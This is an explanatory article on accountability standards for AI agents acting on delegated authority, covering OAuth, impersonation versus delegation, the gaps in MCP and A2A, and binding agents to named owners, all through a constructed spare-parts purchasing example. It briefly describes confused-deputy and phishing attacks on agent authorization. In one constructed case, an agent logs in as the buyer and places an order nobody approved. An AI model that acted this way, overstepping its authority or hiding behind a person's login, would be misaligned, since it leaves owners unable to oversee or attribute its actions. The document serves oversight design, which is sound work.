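# Accountability standards for AI agents acting on delegated authority: owners, limits and approvals

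## What it means for an AI agent to act on someone's authority

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools or other services. People and organizations use agents to buy goods, book travel, write code and change records. In most of these tasks, the agent uses someone else's authority. For example, it spends a company's money or edits a customer's file, and the company or customer bears the consequences. An accountability standard for agents is a set of rules that lets an outsider find out whose authority an agent used and who answers for what it did.

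*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program running in a loop. A user or another system gives the agent an instruction. The agent passes the instruction, along with any context it has, to a large language model, whose output determines which tool the agent calls. The agent feeds the tool's result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the model or the agent's own code ends the task. The user need not see any of the steps in between.

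An ordinary program acts on button clicks and filled-in forms, which leave a fairly clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead get a photographed invoice with a voice message, or a long email thread with a request to deal with it, and must then work out how much authority the person meant to give it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), gives this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new methods of authorization.

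### The parties, and a constructed example

The following case is constructed. A manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to order spare parts. The agent may order only from approved suppliers, for up to €2,000 an order and €20,000 a month, and its authority ends on 31 March. Larger orders need approval. The agent hands some of the work, such as collecting quotes, to sub-agents, which are further agents working under it. Five different parties have a part in each order:

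| Party | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The software that chooses and carries out the actions | The purchasing agent |
| Principal | The person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts in a given task | A buyer in the procurement department |
| Owner | The named person or organization answerable for the agent's existence, permissions and conduct | The head of procurement |
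| Operator | The party that runs the agent's software | A software vendor |
| Relying service | The service that receives the agent's request and must decide whether to carry it out | A supplier's ordering system |

Often one person fills several of these roles. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer to order groceries is principal, owner and operator at once, so if the wrong groceries arrive, there is little doubt about who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in the manufacturer's case. Suppose the agent orders €1,900 worth of bearings that do not fit the machine. The buyer gave the instruction, the head of procurement is answerable for the agent's permissions, the vendor runs the software, and the supplier shipped exactly what the order listed. The supplier knows only what it learned about this arrangement in advance or received with the request.

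### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the two to answering a door and says the identity systems companies are now building for agents will show who is knocking, but not whether to open it.

According to South, any service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organization, at this time. Authentication establishes only who is involved, and it has two parts when an agent acts for a user. The agent must prove that it is the program it claims to be. The user must also log in, and the system must record which permissions the user intends to give the agent.

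In the purchasing example, the supplier's system might verify beyond doubt that a request comes from the manufacturer's agent and that a real buyer is behind it. A €3,500 order would still not be permissible if nobody had approved it. A valid credential also does not show that the task makes sense. The €1,900 order for the wrong bearings would pass every identity check and stay within the spending limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, likewise notes that authentication can establish an identity but does not validate the content of a proposed task.

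### How OAuth works

Most proposals for agent authorization build on OAuth, a framework that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that anyone who has let an app read their calendar has probably used it. The current version, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012.

Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the problems with users sharing their passwords with outside applications. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed for as long as the password lasted. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected. In Hardt's example of the alternative,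 a user asks a server trusted by a photo site to let a printing service fetch the user's photos, and the printing service never learns the password.

For the purchasing agent, the usual sequence would run like this:

1. The agent directs the buyer's browser to an authorization server, the system that decides on and issues access tokens. It has to be one that the supplier trusts.
2. The buyer logs in there and approves the access that the agent is requesting.
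3. The authorization server sends the agent a code, by way of the buyer's browser.
4. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity with its own credentials. In return it gets an access token, a digital credential that tells a relying service what its holder may do.
5. The agent sends the token to the supplier's ordering system along with the order. The system checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

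Each token has a scope, the list of permissions it carries. A token might let the agent place orders but not change the delivery address. The meaning of a scope depends on the service, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues note in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to OAuth for swapping one token for another. Two suppliers could therefore use the same word for different permissions.

Access tokens also expire, often quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The authorization server may issue a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new access tokens, with the same permissions or fewer, without going back to the buyer. An access token's expiry therefore doesn't necessarily end the agent's authority. The purchasing agent might use hundreds of half-hour tokens before 31 March, and something other than the half-hour limit has to stop it from obtaining another on 1 April.

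OAuth's terms can mislead here. The "client" is the application asking for access, here the agent, and the "resource server" is the relying service. The "resource owner" is whoever can grant access to the account. In the example, the buyer is the resource owner, while the head of procurement owns the agent. None of the four roles Hardt defines belongs to a person answerable for the client's conduct.

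South judges that OAuth works well for agents inside a single organization, where one identity system covers everyone and the user is present. It may fall short when an agent crosses organizational boundaries, works unattended for long periods or serves several users at once. The purchasing agent crosses a boundary with every order. In a series of meetings in September 2026, the OAuth working group asked whether some of its old assumptions still hold. One reason Flanagan gives is that software agents are acting with less direct human involvement.

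### Impersonation and delegation

The purchasing agent could use the buyer's authority in two ways. Under impersonation it uses the buyer's own login, or a credential that identifies only the buyer, and the supplier's system sees the buyer. Under delegation it shows its own identity together with the authority that the buyer gave it. Jones and colleagues give the standard definitions. When A impersonates B, A is indistinguishable from B within the rights that the token covers. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting for B. (They call both A and B "principals", a wider use of the word than the one in the table above.)

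The OpenID Foundation whitepaper argues for replacing impersonation with delegation, mainly so that records show whether the user or the agent acted. South observes that services often log an agent's action exactly as they would log the same action by the user. If the buyer later denies having ordered the bearings, the supplier's log shows only the buyer's name, and an investigator cannot tell whether the buyer has forgotten, the agent misread an instruction or a thief used the login. A delegation token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that used it, so the supplier can log both. The supplier can also apply different rules to the agent, such as refusing to let it open a new credit line.

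Impersonation doesn't always mean unlimited access. Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation tokens that have a narrow scope, expire quickly or work only once. Such a token could keep the purchasing agent from doing much damage, but it would still leave no trace that an agent was involved. The case for delegation is fundamentally about attribution, so a company that cares only about capping its losses could get much of what it wants from tightly limited impersonation.

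Delegation also depends on other parties' cooperation. Under the token exchange standard, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token naming both the user and the agent. Some agents don't use such tokens and instead operate a web browser as a person would, clicking through the supplier's site in the buyer's session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. These agents impersonate the user unless the agent's developer and the website both adopt some way of marking the traffic.

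A record that ties every action to a named agent and a named person also raises a privacy concern, because it could be used to follow that person from one service to the next. South suggests cryptographic methods that could let an agent prove it has permission, for example to see a medical record, without revealing its identity, but regards fitting them into existing identity standards and regulations as a significant unsolved problem. After a recent standards meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what follows for the people they act for. The loss of privacy is probably small for spare parts, but would be much larger for an agent that books someone's clinic appointments.

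The argument for delegation seems right about accountability, but a delegation token only partly shows who is accountable. In the example, it would identify the buyer and the agent, but not necessarily the head of procurement or the vendor.

### Interoperability standards and accountability standards

An interoperability standard lets systems from different makers work together by specifying such things as the format of messages and the order in which programs exchange them. An accountability standard lets someone establish who authorized an act and who answers for it. A system can meet the first kind of standard without meeting the second. For example, the purchasing agent could send the supplier's system a correctly formatted order that nobody at the manufacturer had authorized.

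The best-known agent protocols, MCP and A2A, are mainly interoperability standards. MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects agents to one another. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) summarize MCP as covering what an agent can do and A2A as covering which agent can handle a task, and they conclude that "coordination is not governance". They study groups of agents that deliberate and vote, but the distinction also applies to a single purchase, such as an order for bearings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reaches a similar view of A2A, that participants have to make additional arrangements for the authority between them to have any legal effect.

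Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab list authenticating agents, controlling their access and ensuring accountability as distinct parts of the problem. Work on the first two is further along than work on accountability. In its response to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said its focus was the gap between what people expect and what developers have implemented.

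Technical standards tend to stop short of accountability. Kasselman and colleagues cover identity, credentials and authorization in detail and require audit logs, but they leave out compliance criteria, which they say vary with the organization, industry and jurisdiction. That is a sensible reason not to set the amount of a limit, since no standards body should decide that a manufacturer's limit is €2,000. It is a much weaker reason for leaving open whether a limit has to exist in writing, or whether a supplier must be able to check it.

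### What an Internet-Draft is

Much of the technical work on agents' authority exists only as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops OAuth and many other internet standards. Anyone may submit one. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status and express only their authors' opinions. A draft may have no standing until, for instance, a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it as an RFC, the form in which it publishes finished documents. Drafts are valid for at most six months. Hardt's OAuth 2.0 and the token exchange extension carry more weight than drafts because both are RFCs on the IETF's standards track.

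*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) proposes a way for an agent hosted on one company's platform to get access tokens from another company's authorization server. Campbell wrote the draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their employers do not affect its status. The draft's page on the IETF site carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has no formal standing.

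The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which began as an individual submission, has gone a step further. By September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF working group on identity for software workloads, had adopted it and replaced it with a draft under the group's own name. Adoption means that the group has taken on the work, but it can still rewrite the text or drop it. The July version was meant to be published as an informational document, not a standard. A supplier that had built its ordering system around that version would have found it marked inactive two months later.

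## Checking what the agent protocols specify and what they leave open

MCP (the Model Context Protocol) and A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol) both changed considerably in 2026, so some published criticism applies to versions that developers are now replacing. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, gave it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body. MCP revisions are named by date. The Model Context Protocol version list gives 2026-07-28 as the current revision, which replaced 2025-11-25. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's roadmap, sets the next release for 30 March 2027.

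Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* dates version 1.0.0 to 12 March 2026. Kang and Diponegoro mention version 1.0.1 from May, which appears to be the latest. Some companies reached 1.0 only recently. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show its connector moving from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August.

Specifications of this kind separate what a product must do from what it should or may do. A "should" is a strong recommendation, but a developer with a reason to ignore it can still claim compliance.

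### A purchase through MCP

Suppose the purchasing agent needs €3,500 worth of bearings, an order large enough to need approval. The supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers its ordering functions as tools. The agent contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server. The purchase could then go as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. If the supplier restricts access, the server refuses and tells the client where to find the right authorization server.
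2. The client gets an access token for this supplier's server through the usual OAuth sequence, in which the buyer logs in and consents.
3. The client asks which tools are available. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool takes.
4. The model chooses a tool, and the client calls it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has an example close to this one, in which one tool creates a shopping basket and another adds a product to it. The supplier would need a further tool to place the order.
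5. The server checks the token and the inputs. It then either places the order or asks for more information, in which case the client gets an answer and sends the call again.

The whole exchange could comply with MCP without any message containing the €2,000 limit, an approval or the name of the head of procurement.

The first two steps may not happen, because authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that servers reached over the web should follow the OAuth-based rules if they support authorization. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent should instead take its credentials from that machine's settings.

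The July revision did make individual requests easier to control. Under the previous revision, client and server opened a session, and later requests depended on it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, companies had no clean way to decide whether an agent could make a particular call for a particular user without piecing together the session. Now each request is self-contained. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the tool's name also travels in a message header, so a company's gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) can allow or block a call without reading the rest of the message, though the gateway's rules still have to come from elsewhere.

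### The same purchase through A2A

A2A suits a supplier that has its own sales agent to take the request. The purchasing agent first fetches the sales agent's Agent Card, a document at a standard web address. According to Glukhov's *What Is the A2A Protocol?*, the card can list details such as the agent's name, provider, skills and authentication requirements. The purchasing agent then needs credentials, but an early version of the A2A Protocol text, from May 2025, puts the process of obtaining them outside the protocol.

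Next, the purchasing agent sends a message asking for the bearings, and the sales agent opens a task. Tyk's *A2A protocol* lists the standard operations, which include checking on a task, subscribing to its updates and cancelling it. When the sales agent finishes, it can return an order confirmation.

The purchasing agent doesn't see how the sales agent did the work. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a design principle called "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools are built. Competing companies would hardly agree to anything else. But the sales agent might hand the order to a distributor's agent, and the manufacturer might never know.

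### Delegation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to check that each token it receives was meant for it, and forbids it from passing that token on. If the supplier's server needs to reserve stock in a distributor's system, it must use a separate token from the distributor's authorization server.

Without the rule, servers could accept tokens meant for other servers, and a dishonest supplier could use the token the purchasing agent had sent it to order from a competitor in the buyer's name. The specification also warns about the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into using that access for the attacker's purposes.

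The drawback of the rule is that it makes authority hard to trace. The distributor sees a token that belongs to the supplier's server, and MCP does not require that token to identify the manufacturer. Even if every token along the way is valid, the last party may have no way to find out who started the order.

MCP also offers no standard way to give a sub-agent less authority than its parent. If the purchasing agent shares its token with a sub-agent meant only to collect quotes, the sub-agent can place orders too. The maintainers' Model Context Protocol roadmap says that MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser, while the caller may now be an agent acting for an absent user or creating sub-agents that should have narrower authority. The maintainers plan to work on agent identity and delegation, including the token exchange standard, but describe these plans as current thinking, not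 firm commitments.

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) had criticized MCP on these grounds in February, in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They conclude that the protocol lacks a policy layer and support for deep delegation chains, in which a task passes through several agents. They define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. One danger they see in long chains is that each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an outright prohibition. If the purchasing agent misreads a part number, for instance, a quote agent and a sales agent might both pass the mistake along because an order for the wrong bearing still looks like an ordinary request.

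Their point about delegation chains still holds after the July revision, and the roadmap more or less acknowledges this. Their point about policy should be qualified somewhat, because MCP does have a mechanism for limiting permissions, though it is weak for this purpose.

A2A is built for handing tasks to other agents, but an agent can receive a task without also receiving the user's authority to carry it out. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* advises readers not to assume that A2A passes along a user's permissions. Whoever deploys the agents has to arrange that separately.

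A2A 1.0 does let an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorization. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request travels back along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification then explicitly declines to define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. (AGNTCY offers an identity system that would help fill this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out, but its description of the specification is specific enough to check.)

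The supplier's sales agent might pause the bearings task for approval, and a manager at the manufacturer might agree to the €3,500. The manager probably means this one order, but the supplier's software could treat the answer as permission for all large orders. A2A has no rule for deciding which reading is correct. Cancelling the task wouldn't settle the question, because the permission might outlast the task.

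### Identity

When authorization is enabled, MCP requires each client to have an ID. Under MCP's current preferred method, the ID is a web address where the client's developer has published a description of the software. A vendor could publish a single description for all copies of its purchasing software, and then the ID wouldn't distinguish the manufacturer's agent from any other customer's. MCP's security rules also warn that such a description can't by itself stop one program on a user's computer from posing as another.

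Clients should also give a name and version with every request. This helps with troubleshooting but doesn't prove the client's identity, since the client fills in the fields itself.

MCP has stricter rules for identifying users. A server must not rely only on the client to identify a user, and should get the user's identity from the login where possible. The supplier can therefore find out which buyer's account an order came from. MCP has no corresponding rule for the agent's owner, and no field for recording who the owner is.

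Other identity changes in July mostly protect the login. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation notes that when a response identifies the authorization server it came from, clients must now check that server. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal the buyer's authorization, but the supplier learns nothing new about who is responsible for the agent.

In A2A, the Agent Card belongs to the agent receiving the request, so although it can name a provider, it doesn't show who is accountable for the agent making the request. The purchasing agent reads the card of the supplier's sales agent, but the supplier has to judge the purchasing agent by its credentials. The May 2025 text required servers to authenticate every request according to the requirements in their cards, and those requirements can differ between suppliers.

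A2A also supports signed cards, which can help a caller confirm where a card came from. Lin (2026) cautions in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a card is not an authorization decision. Operators still have to validate credentials, choose which cards to trust and restrict which agents others can reach.

Suppose the bearings are the wrong size and the buyer has left the company. The supplier has the buyer's old account and perhaps the name of the vendor's software, but no verifiable link to the head of procurement. Someone at the supplier would probably find the right person with a phone call, but that gets less practical as orders increase and come from unfamiliar companies.

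### Policy

MCP servers must "implement proper access controls", but the specification leaves implementers to decide what is proper. Its main mechanism is the scope. The scopes a server requires may depend on the contents of a request, so a supplier could define one scope for ordinary orders and another for large ones.

If the agent tries to place the €3,500 order with only the ordinary scope, the server should refuse and name the missing one. A client acting for a user should then request a new token from the authorization server that adds the missing scope to those it already had. The buyer sees a login page and agrees, and the order goes through. In MCP, this is a "step-up" flow.

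This wouldn't enforce the manufacturer's rules, even though it looks like an approval process. The supplier chose the threshold, so the €2,000 limit has no effect unless someone has told the supplier about it. The buyer can also agree to the larger scope without having the right to approve larger orders. Unless the supplier creates a separate scope for each purchase, the agent can keep placing large orders until the new token expires, and perhaps longer if it also has a refresh token.

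The other limits are even harder to express as scopes. No single supplier can enforce the €20,000 monthly limit, because each one sees only its own orders. MCP also does not require the authorization server to be given the 31 March end date, so the server could keep issuing tokens after that date.

Repeated requests can also lead to duplicate orders. Suppose the agent places a valid €1,900 order and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) directs the client to send the request again as a new request with a new ID. The supplier might then ship two lots for €3,800, although each order was under the limit. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. It is up to the supplier to refuse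 to check out the same basket twice, as a careful one would.

A2A offers less here. Its library for the Go language, documented on pkg.go.dev, includes an error for callers that lack permission, so an agent can refuse a request in a standard way, but the agent's operator decides the grounds for refusal. AGNTCY argues that permissions should belong to a task rather than an agent, because an agent can pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. In the purchasing example, permission to buy only these bearings would be safer than a general permission to make purchases.

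### Human oversight

MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs before sending them. None of this is mandatory, and the specification doesn't prescribe an interface.

Even an application that follows the advice produces only a local confirmation. The buyer clicks "allow" inside the agent's software, and the supplier receives the same order whether or not the buyer was asked.

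The client also has to know which operations are sensitive. MCP tools can carry annotations, which are hints about behavior, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. But clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), people often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and no single server's annotations can describe it.

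#### Elicitation

Elicitation is MCP's feature for asking the user something during a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of fields, which the client shows to the user as a form. In URL mode, the server sends a web address and the user deals with that page directly, which keeps passwords and payment details away from the agent. In both modes, the client returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel", with "cancel" covering cases such as closing the window without choosing.

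Suppose the supplier's server asks the user to confirm an order for €3,500 and the client answers "accept". That answer comes from the agent's own software. The person behind it is presumably the buyer, who may have no right to approve the order, and the supplier can't check this from the message.

A response to an elicitation may not come from a person. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in the coding agent Codex that automatically rejects every elicitation, for use when nobody is available to respond. Rejecting is the safe choice, but a client could just as easily accept everything, and the supplier would receive the same response as if a person had clicked to accept.

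In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The client doesn't directly receive information about what happened there, and the server has to check whether the user finished.

URL mode could still support a proper approval, because the supplier controls the page and can require a login. However, an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into completing the login, so to prevent phishing the server must make sure that the same user starts and completes an authorization flow. This conflicts with the approval of a €3,500 order, which the buyer must start and somebody else, with the right to approve it, must finish. The supplier could build a second approval step on its own site, but it would have to design that step itself because MCP doesn't provide one.

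Some companies already plan to use elicitation for confirmations. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase mentions confirming the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. That seems adequate for a developer working alone, who is both the person at the keyboard and the person entitled to decide, but it isn't adequate for the manufacturer.

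A2A's pause for authorization comes closer to what the manufacturer needs, because the request can go to someone other than the person who started the task. But A2A doesn't require this pause before a large purchase or define what counts as proof that a manager agreed.

### Kang and Diponegoro's scores

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro scored five protocols on six dimensions of governance. Besides MCP and A2A, they looked at IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations. Each protocol could get 2 points per dimension for full support and 1 for partial support, but none got a 2 on any dimension.

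| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserving dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| ACP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/12 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/12 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/12 |

The protocols' poor totals mostly measure support for decisions by groups of agents. Kang and Diponegoro's main example is five agents deciding whether a system's design meets compliance requirements, and they draw their dimensions partly from parliamentary procedure and theories of collective decision-making. The purchasing agent doesn't need to hold a vote or record a minority opinion before ordering bearings.

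Of the six dimensions, only human escalation and audit are directly relevant to the purchase. MCP and ERC-8004 would each score 1 out of 4 on those two combined, and the other three would score 0. More importantly, the six dimensions leave out owner identity and delegated limits, so a protocol could score 12/12 and still give the supplier no way to learn who owns the agent or how much it may spend.

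The zeros for human escalation are the finding most relevant to approvals. Kang and Diponegoro decided that elicitation only solicits input from a user, which seems right, but their explanation of A2A's zero doesn't mention the pause for authorization. By their own rules, a feature that covers part of a dimension earns a partial score, so A2A arguably deserved a 1 here and a total of 2/12.

Several details are also wrong or out of date. The paper refers to "MCP v1.1", although MCP versions are identified by dates. It says A2A moved to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but the move happened in 2025. It also says A2A version 1.0.1 introduced extensions, which *A2A Protocol Tech Update* (2026) had already listed in March. The same update reports that IBM's ACP has become part of A2A, so ACP probably shouldn't count as a separate protocol any more.

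MCP's single point is now doubtful too. Kang and Diponegoro awarded it for audit partly because MCP sessions tracked the connection, but the July revision removed sessions. The revision also deprecated MCP's logging feature and pointed developers to outside tools, which leaves room for the current separate audit proposals.

The specifications themselves still show that neither protocol has a standard way to state an agent's owner or limits, or to prove an approval. But the scores are poor evidence of how large that gap is, and a score of 1/12 does not mean that MCP does a twelfth of what accountability requires.

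### The case for narrow protocols

Supporters of MCP can reply that a protocol should do one job and leave the rest to other layers. Web shops take orders over HTTP, which has no field for a spending limit, yet companies still control what their employees buy. A protocol that defined every company's approval rules would be slow to agree on and hard to implement.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) goes further and argues that many of July's technical changes are governance features. A gateway can base authorization decisions on the new headers, and trace identifiers, which link related requests, can form the basis of an audit trail. An optional MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, also lets an organization decide centrally which servers its users' agents can reach.

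In the purchasing example, the manufacturer could route all of the agent's traffic through its own gateway and block orders above €2,000 there. MCP allows a supplier to copy chosen inputs into headers for the gateway to read. But the gateway needs to know the price. In MCP's own shopping-basket example, the calls contain a basket ID and a product code, and the price stays with the supplier. The manufacturer would have to get a quote first or require its suppliers to include the total in the final call.

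The defense is therefore mostly right within one company. The manufacturer can set its own limits, choose its own approvers and enforce both before a request leaves the company. It would gain very little from adding these rules to MCP.

It doesn't work as well when two companies have to check each other's authority. Suppose the manufacturer records approvals in its own policy system, while the supplier accepts proof of authority only as a signed file in the supplier's own format. Both companies' software can comply fully with MCP and A2A, but the supplier still can't tell whether anybody approved the €3,500 order. It can either trust every order with a valid token or hold the order and phone the manufacturer.

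The two companies could agree on a format by contract. That might be tedious but manageable for the purchasing agent, which may order only from approved suppliers. It would be unworkable for an agent that can buy from any shop it finds online.

A shared format could be an extension to either protocol rather than part of its core. In A2A, an agent can mark an extension as required in its card and refuse callers that don't support it. A supplier could use this to require an owner's name and an approval before its sales agent accepted a large order. MCP's authorization extensions are optional, so there the supplier would have to impose the requirement itself.

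But an extension helps only if both sides have adopted the same one. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A by June 2026. They say A2A had been public for more than six months by then, but it had been public for fourteen, which makes the absence more significant. Payment protocols offer a common format for some purchases, and people disagree about whether agents need new protocols for the rest.

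The table below sets out the gaps in MCP 2026-07-28 and A2A 1.0, as they affect the purchasing agent.

| | Required | Optional or recommended | Left to implementers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegation** | MCP servers that use tokens accept only those meant for them and never pass them on. | An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for authorization. | Tracing authority to its source, narrowing it for sub-agents, and setting how long a permission lasts | A quote-collecting sub-agent places orders, or a distributor can't tell that an order began with the manufacturer. |
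| **Identity** | MCP clients need an ID if the server uses authorization. A2A servers authenticate callers as their cards specify. | MCP authorization as a whole; signed Agent Cards in A2A | Naming the agent's owner and telling one customer's agent from another's | The supplier knows the buyer's account but can't identify the head of procurement. |
| **Policy** | MCP servers apply access controls of their own choosing. | Scopes and requests for additional scopes in MCP | Spending limits, monthly totals, end dates and protection against duplicate orders | The buyer agrees to a larger scope, and the agent goes on placing orders above €2,000. |
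| **Human oversight** | Neither protocol requires a person to approve a purchase. | Confirmation prompts and elicitation in MCP; the authorization pause in A2A | Deciding who may approve an order and proving that they did | The supplier receives "accept" and ships €3,500 worth of bearings that nobody entitled to approve the order has seen. |

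## Binding an agent to an accountable owner

An owner binding is a link between an agent and its owner that a relying service or an auditor can check. MCP and A2A have no standard way to create this link, so in a dispute over bearings the supplier may have only a former buyer's account as evidence. Many agents are even harder to trace because they have no identity of their own and log in as the person they work for.

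### An order the buyer never saw

Suppose that, to save time, the buyer lets the purchasing agent use the buyer's username and password for the supplier's website. While the buyer is on holiday, the agent reads an email from the maintenance department about a noisy conveyor, concludes that the bearings need replacing and orders €1,900 worth. The order is under the limit, the supplier is on the approved list and the password is correct. Because the agent used the buyer's login, the supplier's log records that the buyer placed the order at 2:14 a.m.

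When the invoice arrives, the buyer truthfully denies having seen the order. Because the agent impersonated the buyer, the supplier's log can't show which of them placed it. The vendor that runs the agent may have logs showing what happened, but the supplier can't check them against anything, and the vendor has a stake in the outcome.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from 27 August 2026, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Sharing credentials does the most damage in fields that need non-repudiation (proof of an action that the person responsible can't later deny). NIST's examples are financial transactions and the sharing of health information. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a group of identity specialists ranks credential sharing as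 the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members report that AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' logins to read files and email about possible mergers, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group doesn't name the firms, so these reports show that the practice has reached sensitive work but not how widespread it is there.

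Shared logins also weaken the tools companies use to catch intruders. The OpenID Foundation group points out that these tools rely on each credential belonging to one actor with fairly steady habits. After an agent has ordered at night under the buyer's name for a few months, an order at 2:14 a.m. no longer looks odd, even if a thief with the same password placed it. Individuals also have reason to care, because Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026).

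An agent that runs on the buyer's laptop under the buyer's user account can open the buyer's files and act in the buyer's name without the buyer handing over a password. NIST treats this as another form of impersonation and recommends running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

The August post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the identity of the user or system operating the agent. This would fix the supplier's log, but the agent also has to be bound to the head of procurement, whom this approach, like a delegation token, could leave out.

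The August post promised a follow-up on principles for durable agent design. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), came out on 27 October. Both are blog posts, so they aren't binding. They belong to a project that began in February with a concept paper, which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which the August post had listed as a draft.

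### From naming an owner to closing the registration

The manufacturer and the supplier would take six steps to bind the purchasing agent to its owner. Some details come from guides by ABT Labs and Tech Jack Solutions, which adapt the routines companies use for employees' accounts.

1. The manufacturer names an owner, who should have the power to change the agent's permissions and shut it down. The head of procurement qualifies. The buyer doesn't, and neither does a shared mailbox called "procurement automation".
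2. The head of procurement registers the agent in a list that the manufacturer controls. ABT Labs would have the entry include a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive and a risk tier. Tech Jack Solutions would also record the model version and where the agent runs.
3. The manufacturer's identity system issues the agent its own credential. A strong one uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
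4. The identity system links the credential to the owner by signing a statement that this key belongs to this agent and that the head of procurement answers for it. The head of procurement should have to accept the role first, or any employee could register an agent in the boss's name.
5. The supplier checks the link. It needs the manufacturer's public key, proof that the sender holds the agent's private key, and a way to find out whether the registration is still current. If a check fails, the supplier should refuse the request and not fall back on a key it saved earlier.
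6. When the head of procurement leaves, a successor accepts the agent or the manufacturer closes the registration.

The last step is probably the easiest to neglect. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually knows which accounts to close, but it may never have heard of the purchasing agent. The agent goes on ordering parts, and every signature remains valid, while the owner named in the credential has been gone since January. Tech Jack Solutions calls the result an orphaned identity. A simple precaution is to search the register for every departing employee and suspend any agent that has no new owner by that person's last day. (Suspending the agent also means withdrawing its credentials, which is a harder problem when other agents hold authority from it.)

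The register should keep former owners' names and the dates they served, because a dispute in May could concern an order from February. The credential the supplier sees could name the post (head of procurement), while the register records who holds it. The credential then stays correct when staff change, although the supplier has to ask the manufacturer for the person's name.

### Four strengths of binding

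Suppose a thief wants the supplier to send bearings to a rented warehouse and bill the manufacturer. How hard this is depends on what the supplier accepts as evidence of who owns the agent.

| Evidence | What it proves | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared name | The sender typed this name | Type the same name |
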